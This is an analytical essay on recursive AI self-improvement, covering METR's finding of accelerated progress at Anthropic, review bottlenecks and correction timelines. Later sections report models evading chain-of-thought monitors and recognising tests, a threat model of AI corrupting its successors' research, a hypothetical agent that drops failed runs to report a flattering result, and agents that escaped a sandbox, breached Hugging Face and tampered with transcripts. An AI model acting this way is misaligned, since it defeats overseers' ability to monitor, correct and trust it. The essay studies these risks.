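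The cost of training data grows when AI companies try to cover many kinds of work. According to press reports cited by Forethought, Mercor, a marketplace for experts, had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and its competitor Surge AI about $1 billion. These figures overstate spending on advanced training data because they include the firms' margins, simpler work and sales to other customers.

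A reader commenting on an Epoch AI article predicted that companies would have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI research was automated. The reader gave this as a main reason to doubt a software-only explosion, because after so much effort the approach would already have diminishing returns. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning matters for estimates of r. If past progress depended on rapidly growing spending on human experts, automated researchers would have to replace those experts' contribution as well as the work of the company's own staff.

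AI-built training environments could remove much of the cost most easily where a program can check the answers. Elsewhere, a badly designed check might reward work that only looks good, and human experts would still have to find such errors. The savings could therefore come in coding long before they come in fields that depend on human judgement.

Some data from the physical world could be collected quickly. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, although competition would push them to share. But recordings of doctors at work can't show whether an untested drug is safe. In fields like drug development, the length of trials would limit the pace of progress until simulations became good enough to replace some of them.

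### Chips that take years to build

Automated research could also produce better hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the software feedback loop as one of three in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps to design chips and could speed up robotics enough to automate chip production. But unlike software improvements, most of these gains would require years of manufacturing and construction.

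If AI models helped a chip maker improve its designs by 14% and make a year's design progress in five months, that progress would be 2.4 times as fast as usual.

Faster chip design would not reduce the time needed to manufacture and test the chips, expand factories, or build data centres and supply them with power. If design takes 18 months, followed by 12 months of manufacturing and testing and 12 months of installation, making design 2.4 times as fast would reduce the total from 42 months to 31.5, and even instant design would reduce it only to 24.

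A single 14% gain would also be small compared with the growth in the number of chips, since OpenAI's computing capacity grew many times over in the two years to the end of 2025. Repeated design improvements could still add up over several generations of chips. AI can also write faster programs for chips that companies already own, but this counts as software progress and doesn't require making new chips.

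Hardware lead times delay the feedback from better chips by years, but they don't prevent software progress from accelerating in the meantime. If software progress stalled because a company lacked computing power for experiments, progress could speed up again when new chips arrived.

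## Whether AI progress has already sped up

If AI systems were already speeding up their own development, measures of AI capability should be rising faster than they used to. Public measures show little sign of this over the past year. Anthropic's internal data show capability rising about twice as fast as before, but the company has withheld most of the evidence.

### The public measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can detect a broad change in the pace of AI progress even after models have mastered some of its benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On OpenAI's version of the index, the rise since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, or 17% faster. Because the two versions are different measures, that difference is too small to show an acceleration. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's version has few data points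 and that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol score almost the same on it, although they differ substantially on other tests.

METR's time horizons seem to show a clearer change. In January 2026, METR put their doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. But the 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, and METR's correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

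A larger problem is that METR has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and Claude Mythos Preview has already reached that limit. Over eight months, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 57 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and to about 104 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR's current tasks can't distinguish these two cases, so they can't show whether horizons are now growing faster.

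By a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, which the futurist Ramez Naam cites, five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. A doubling time of 89 days would correspond to about 20 points a year, faster than Epoch AI's index has risen. Together, the public measures are consistent with fast but fairly steady progress.

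### What METR found at Anthropic

Public charts leave out models that a company uses only internally. METR therefore spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal benchmark scores and training data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

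The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made different assumptions about the spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

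The result depends a lot on unreleased models. METR included three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models continue along the steeper line, which makes this much harder to believe. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models.

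Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement.

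There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment for the work, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR acknowledged that the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have reached a different estimate from it.

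### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) summarises the current test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

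The company's position changed within a few months. The table combines statements that four writers quote or summarise, including Zinner, whose *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares two Anthropic documents published a day apart.

| Anthropic document, 2026 | Estimate or conclusion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Research significantly faster, but not yet twofold | Brinsa |
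| August risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, though exceeding 2 was plausible | Brinsa |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5; threshold not met | Mowshowitz |
| Prospectus for investors, early November | Might "imminently" meet the threshold | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
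| Amended prospectus, 10 November | Threshold met | Zinner |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. Zinner points out that the system card and the amended prospectus can both be true, even though the shared model makes them seem contradictory. The card is about one model. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

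The announcement that Anthropic has met the threshold is therefore partly a forecast. It is good evidence that the company takes the acceleration seriously, since meeting the threshold brings obligations, but it adds little to METR's evidence that the acceleration has already happened. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

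The test compares recent progress with Anthropic's fastest earlier pace, but METR's figure of 1.9 compares it with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for the company. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 25% higher than that average, the speed-up relative to the fastest pace is only about 1.5.

### Other reasons for a steeper line

Mowshowitz accepts that AI is speeding up research, but he sees at least some chance that Anthropic's trend line changed because the company was catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the ECI, and it has since gained resources and changed its focus. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now score about the same on Epoch AI's version of the index.

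Suppose the leading company's score rises 15 points a year, and a rival 10 points behind speeds up from 10 points a year to 20. The rival catches up after two years, but the best score in the industry has risen by 15 points a year throughout. After that, the rival can't keep gaining 20 points a year without making the industry's best score rise faster too.

METR's analysis gives this doubt some support. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

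The combined revenue of AI companies can also accelerate while each company grows at a steady rate. Benjamin Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. Revenue would be evidence of a real acceleration only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after it made up most of the total.

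New training methods can speed up progress as well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Around that time, companies began training models to reason at length before answering. AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so this near-doubling of the pace happened without much help from automated research.

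More computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. That conclusion doesn't cover the compute used for experiments, which could also have contributed. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR thinks they can't explain why it lasted.

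METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. The evidence that METR could publish for this split is fairly weak. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and with AI they try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight.

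### How much AI would have to help

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose half of that progress comes from computing power and half from software. If computing power's contribution stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, and uses a range of two to three.

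She then assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under these assumptions, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. More labour is needed if compute is harder to replace. For example, with a ρ of −0.2 in the formula for labour and chips, tripling the pace takes about 12 times as much.

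Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI's help is now equivalent to having about ten times the research labour. This is close to the employees' estimate, but neither figure is reliable enough for the match to be strong evidence.

Cotra says that if AI's help with research keeps growing and each gain speeds up the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the outcome could be more gradual if, as she also argues, new ideas get harder to find. AI's contribution could then rise from 10 times the labour to 20 and then 40 times, while progress stayed at twice its old pace.

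### Splitting the loop into links

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists, 2026) divides the feedback from better AI to faster progress into separate effects. Researchers can estimate each effect separately, then combine the estimates to work out which outcome is more likely.

Suppose a new model raises research output by 30%. Because experiments have to wait for chips, algorithms improve only 15% faster. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress speeds up by 7.5%. These figures are invented, but the result depends on all three steps, so it helps to measure each one. If the model raised research output by 60% and the other two steps stayed the same, overall progress would speed up by 15%. The acceleration would sustain itself only if later models kept raising the pace even as ideas became harder to find.

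The paper's rough calibration suggested that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how much improvements in models speed up algorithmic progress. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or computing power, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

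METR later looked for such shortages at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is weak evidence for a sharp transition rather than a gradual one, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion.

The paper also includes a wish list of data for AI companies to release. Whitfill and Cunningham say the companies have published a lot of useful data recently but could release much more. Data on the most uncertain link would be especially valuable, such as how quickly a company's algorithms improved, alongside how much of the work AI did and how many chips researchers had for experiments. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its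 models after pre-training had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same.

### Naam's sceptical estimate

Naam expects very rapid progress but no runaway explosion. He calculates in a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where programs can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, but thinks a general explosion would probably need a major conceptual breakthrough.

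Much of Naam's case rests on the difference between benchmarks and real research. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, agents reached an 80% success rate without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July figure was similar to the January-to-July average. Naam uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb to calculate that GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He also notes that Anthropic reported no cases in which AI completed research tasks autonomously.

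These are different kinds of tasks, as Naam acknowledges, so the ratio of 16 doesn't measure how far benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities. The flat trend up to July is more relevant, but OpenAI's later figures, which run to October, show large gains on tasks of two to eight hours.

Naam's estimate can be compared with METR's by treating the loop like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's example, where *k* has to reach 1. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1, *k* is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Each unit of progress then leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, so feedback makes total progress 11% to 25% faster. The table shows the *k* implied by METR's range if AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

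| Pace compared with before | Share of current progress due to AI (*k*) | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

The result agrees with Naam at the low end of METR's range. At METR's central estimate, the loop still falls short of sustaining itself but is much closer than he thinks. The comparison is crude because it treats *k* as constant. If better models raise *k*, the loop could reach the threshold later without any conceptual breakthrough. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

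Smith is agnostic about the calculation, which he says must depend on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects even without an explosion. But whether that takes two years or fifteen matters a great deal for safety.

### What to look for in 2027

If AI progress doubled in speed and stayed there, each year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. That would be a large change but a fairly gradual transition. A sharp transition would require the pace to keep rising, for example from two years of progress in one year to four in the next.

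| Measurement | Would favour a sharp transition | Would favour a gradual transition |
|---|---|---|
| Best public score on Epoch AI's index | Rises by 28 points or more in a year | Rises by about 14 to 16 points |
| Anthropic's AECI scores | The pace keeps increasing after Anthropic has caught up | The pace stays near twofold or falls back towards the industry's |
| METR's time horizons, with new long tasks | Doubling times keep getting shorter | Horizons still double about every four months |
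| AI's share of research | AI makes major contributions to model training alone, and progress speeds up as its share grows | AI's share grows but progress doesn't speed up |

METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though employees described early signs of such contributions. The last row could therefore change before the benchmark scores do.

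Deliberate delays will make the scores harder to interpret. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that Anthropic is adding six weeks of safety work before the large-scale training of each new model, until at least January. If a generation used to take 18 weeks, it would now take 24, and the pace would fall by a quarter even if AI helped as much as before. Anthropic's index could also flatten without a real slowdown, because models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its tests.

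A real increase might not be obvious for some time. METR's confidence interval runs up to 2.8, so a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 times the old pace could easily look like noise. An increase to four times the old pace would be much clearer, but if confirming it took six months of data, the company would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

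## How human understanding could fall behind

Premise 3 is that human understanding of AI systems will not keep up with their development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that, for each key part of a piece of research, someone responsible for it should be able to explain, without help from AI, how it works and how the team produced it. This standard is more realistic than expecting one person to know everything. It also doesn't require anyone to explain what happens inside a trained network beyond what the field already knows.

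A team could fall short of this standard in four ways. The table shows how each might happen in an experiment on the order of training documents.

| How people lose track | Example | Would slower progress prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces more than people can review | Agents run 400 comparisons in a week, and the team has time to check 40 | Yes, if the company uses the time to train reviewers |
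| People delegate decisions along with the work | An agent decides which documents count as carefully written, and nobody looks at its rule | No |
| People lose skills they no longer use | Training goes wrong, and nobody on the team has diagnosed such a fault for years | No |
| People can't follow the methods or reasoning | An agent finds an order that works better, but nobody can explain why | Not by itself |

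Human understanding could fall behind if AI systems produce research faster than people can review it, and this risk depends on how fast research moves. People could also fall behind in a slow transition if they delegate decisions to AI, lose their research skills, or can't follow the methods AI uses, because these problems depend on who does the research and how.

### More output than people can review

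The most detailed evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at an ordinary company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

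The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

If these figures cover the same period, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

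He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. They are even less reassuring about research, because faulty customer software often crashes or draws complaints, while an experiment with a wrong conclusion can look just like one with a right conclusion.

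Studies of open-source software have mixed findings on how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than human-written changes. A study by He and colleagues also found slightly more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable human-written ones. Reviewers can therefore examine individual AI changes quite carefully while the number of unexamined changes keeps growing. In leading open-source AI projects, which are closer to AI research, Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code increased.

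Speed matters because companies need time to hire and train reviewers. Spread over ten years, the 3.1-fold increase would have been about 12% a year, which many companies could match with new staff. At this company it took little more than a year. OpenAI reports that documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other work. Agents' work per researcher grew far more, 11-fold from May to October. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that human review would struggle to keep up. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who said staff had no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read what another had produced.

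### Decisions that people delegate without noticing

A person who asks an agent to test a new document order also leaves many smaller choices to the agent, such as how to measure improvement and which failed runs to discard. Suppose the new order helps in six runs out of ten. The agent blames three of the other four runs on faulty hardware, excludes them, and reports an improvement in six runs out of seven. The person who approves a larger test may never learn that the agent made this judgement, and so can't question it.

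People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, but that doesn't protect them from this problem, because the choices are part of the tasks they delegate. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve it, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only when something seems wrong. People working this way would not step in to correct a mistaken choice that looks reasonable.

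According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's researchers find that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

Working out what an agent decided and why can also take a long time. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the test with two unpublished NeurIPS papers, the team reports spending over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. A researcher who runs four agents at once could not give each one that much time.

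Senior researchers have always left small choices to junior colleagues, who remember the choices, can answer questions about them later and become better researchers by making them. If an AI agent makes these choices instead, the reasons may exist only in a log that nobody reads.

### Skills that people stop practising

Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. On average, using AI didn't make the developers significantly more efficient. It also left them worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which are skills people need to check an agent's work.

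The experiments show that people learn less when AI helps them, not that experts forget what they know, so the result applies most directly to new staff. If a company replaced a fifth of its researchers each year, and the new ones never did the work by hand, about half of its staff would lack that experience after three years. A slower transition could make this worse, because more of the experienced staff would leave before it ended.

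Experienced researchers may lose skills too. Bodkin and colleagues quote a statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that people are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models and that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's impression, but it fits the falling attendance at OpenAI's help sessions, where staff now get less practice diagnosing colleagues' failed experiments.

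Losing a skill doesn't matter if people no longer need it. Few programmers can write the instructions that a processor runs, because the programs that translate their code into those instructions hardly ever make mistakes. AI agents are far less reliable, and while they still fail at more than half of the longer tasks researchers give them, people need the skills to find out what went wrong.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

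People have never fully understood the AI systems they build. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple step many times using an enormous amount of computing power, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe completely. Pachocki says the largest training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that the results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. Researchers can partly compensate by knowing exactly how they trained and tested a model. If AI systems invent the training methods and tests, people could lose that knowledge too.

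OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check how its models behave in new situations. Its reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and monitors look for signs of misaligned goals in those steps. The method depends on how OpenAI trains the models. The company rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

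Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

OpenAI's tests of its 2026 models show the same trend. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which OpenAI called a serious decline. The model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new model evaded this kind of monitoring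 better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz adds that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the reasoning and the actions, but he expects the method to lose most of its value in the cases where it matters most.

A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that it hides misbehaviour better. Suppose monitors catch 80 of an older model's 100 misbehaviours and flag a newer model 40 times. The newer model may have misbehaved 50 times and been just as easy to catch, or 100 times and been half as easy to catch. OpenAI also acknowledges that models sometimes recognise when they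 are being tested, which makes good results weaker evidence of good behaviour.

Slower progress would not make a given model's reasoning easier to follow, but it would give researchers more time to find other ways of checking it.

### Flaws that pass into later models

Each of these four problems makes an honest mistake more likely to go unnoticed. The danger is greater if the AI doing the research is misaligned. According to the passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's threat model includes a system that corrupts research that later decisions depend on. It might interfere with evaluations, produce unsuitable training data, weaken research software or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI warns that the corrupted work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm. If it got past automated checks and human review, it could undermine the research and safety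 measures for future models.

Suppose an evaluation of honesty fails to detect one kind of misleading answer. The company chooses the training data that produce the best score, and these data encourage such answers. The next model then misleads people in the way the evaluation can't detect, and it helps write the evaluation for its own successor. This could happen by accident, or a misaligned system could cause it deliberately. Either way, Bodkin and colleagues note that the company may not be able to detect a flaw once it is in a trained model, and that correcting it requires expensive retraining.

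Occasional checks are less likely to catch deliberate corruption than repeated honest mistakes. Suppose reviewers closely examine a random tenth of the agents' work. If an agent makes the same honest mistake in 20 places, the reviewers have an 88% chance of examining at least one of them. But if a misaligned agent makes one harmful change, they have a 10% chance of examining it, and they still have to recognise that it is harmful.

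OpenAI's threat model describes what a system could do, so it isn't evidence that any system has corrupted its successors. But some of the behaviour this would require has already occurred in milder forms. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

### Whether people need to understand it all

People already depend on many systems that no single person understands, including large software projects. This works if somebody understands each part, other people can find that person, and serious failures are visible. AI companies could organise automated research in the same way, and the standard that Bodkin and colleagues propose allows it. However, if an agent designed, built and tested a part by itself, there may be nobody who understands that part. Bodkin and colleagues also note that industries which certify people's knowledge, such as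 nuclear power, work with engineered systems whose principles are well understood, an advantage that AI developers don't have.

AI could also explain and check the work of other AI systems. This would help most when there is more research than people can read, because the number of AI reviewers can grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. It requires the explanations to be honest and the reviewers to make different mistakes from the researchers. Two independent reviewers that each miss a tenth of serious flaws would together miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model with the same blind spots would still miss one in ten.

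Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight is still an unsolved problem. They propose a test in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and sees whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. Good results would be strong evidence that AI checking works, at least against the kinds of sabotage the company had thought of. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the test mostly concerns automated oversight and wouldn't show whether the people involved understood the research.

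A further hope is that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, will improve. Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity, which could help even when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. But interpretability would have to improve as fast as models become more capable, and it would have to work on designs that AI systems invent. Pachocki also thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory soon of how models generalise from their training without help from more powerful AI. Part of this hope therefore depends on automated alignment research, which people would have to be able to trust before they had that theory.

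Pachocki's essay deserves weight because he can see internal results that outsiders can't, and because it reflects badly on his own company. He writes that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Yet he also says OpenAI is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI playing a growing part in its own development, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

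He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If companies slowed down whenever they could no longer monitor their systems, premise 3 would partly counteract premise 2. For that to work, companies would have to notice that their monitoring was no longer adequate and be willing to fall behind competitors that carried on.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect when human understanding is falling behind. An independent auditor would choose an important experiment or change and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. If they couldn't explain it well enough, they would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until they could. The indicators that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't measure how well staff understand the research. The closest is OpenAI's record of how often researchers intervene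 in an agent's work, but a researcher might intervene because they understood a mistake or only because the result looked wrong. The evidence that understanding is falling behind therefore still consists mostly of falling review rates, weaker monitoring and researchers' own accounts.

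## How much time is left to correct errors

Premise 4 is that the time left to correct errors will shrink as progress speeds up and people understand less of what they build. To correct an error in an AI system, people have to notice it, diagnose the cause, develop a fix, and check that the fix works. Whether they finish in time depends on how long these steps take compared with the time between model generations.

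### Correction time and generation time

Suppose a company produces a new model every 24 weeks and starts on the next one immediately. Its latest model has a flaw that takes ten weeks to correct: four to notice, two to diagnose, two to fix, and two to check the fix. The company has a tested fix 14 weeks before it finishes the successor.

If progress becomes five times as fast, as in OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, a generation takes about five weeks, and the company finishes two successors before the fix is ready. The flawed model may have helped build the first successor, which may have helped build the second.

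This assumes that people correct errors no faster than before. The last three rows of the table show what happens if correction speeds up too.

| Scenario | Weeks per generation | Weeks to correct the flaw | Correction time divided by generation time | Successors finished before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 24 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Progress five times as fast | 4.8 | 10 | 2.1 | 2 |
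| The same, with correction twice as fast | 4.8 | 5 | 1.04 | 1 |
| The same, with instant diagnosis and fixing | 4.8 | 6 | 1.25 | 1 |
| The same, with correction five times as fast | 4.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last row, correcting an error takes the same share of the time between model generations as it does today, although the company's models improve five times as fast. The ratio of correction time to generation time therefore matters more than the pace alone. Speeding up only some of the correction steps helps much less, for the same reason that automating only part of AI research helps less. Even if AI could diagnose and fix the flaw instantly, people would still need six weeks to notice it and check the fix, and the company would finish a successor before then.

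If a correction takes ten weeks, it is ready before the next generation as long as progress is less than 2.4 times as fast as in the first row. At 1.9 times the old pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a 24-week generation would shrink to about 13 weeks, which still leaves enough time. A threefold speed-up, which METR would not find surprising, would shrink it to eight weeks, two weeks less than the correction needs. In the tenfold scenario that Chan and colleagues calculate, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks, so two years' worth would happen during one correction.

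A company might instead keep its 24-week generations and make each improvement five times as large. It would then have time to correct the flaw, but it would have tested the fix on a much weaker model than the one where the fix has to work.

Passing a flaw to a successor isn't always irreversible, because the company could return to an older model. At five times the old pace, though, each ten weeks it went back would lose what used to be almost a year of progress. Short generations also let the company include a finished fix in a new main training run within about five weeks, instead of waiting up to 24. But none of this helps if one of the successors can already take over, which is the situation that the claim about a first critical try describes.

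### From the first warning to containment

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long correction can take at today's pace. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal research model, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Artifactory is the service that supplied the agents with software packages.

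| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents' activity in the research environment, but the evaluation continues |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and blocks the routes they used |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the security evaluations |
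| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and starts to contain them |

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

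Staff had noticed part of the problem about eight weeks before the containment on 20 July, so the longest delay was in diagnosing it. In June, responders traced the alert to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication.

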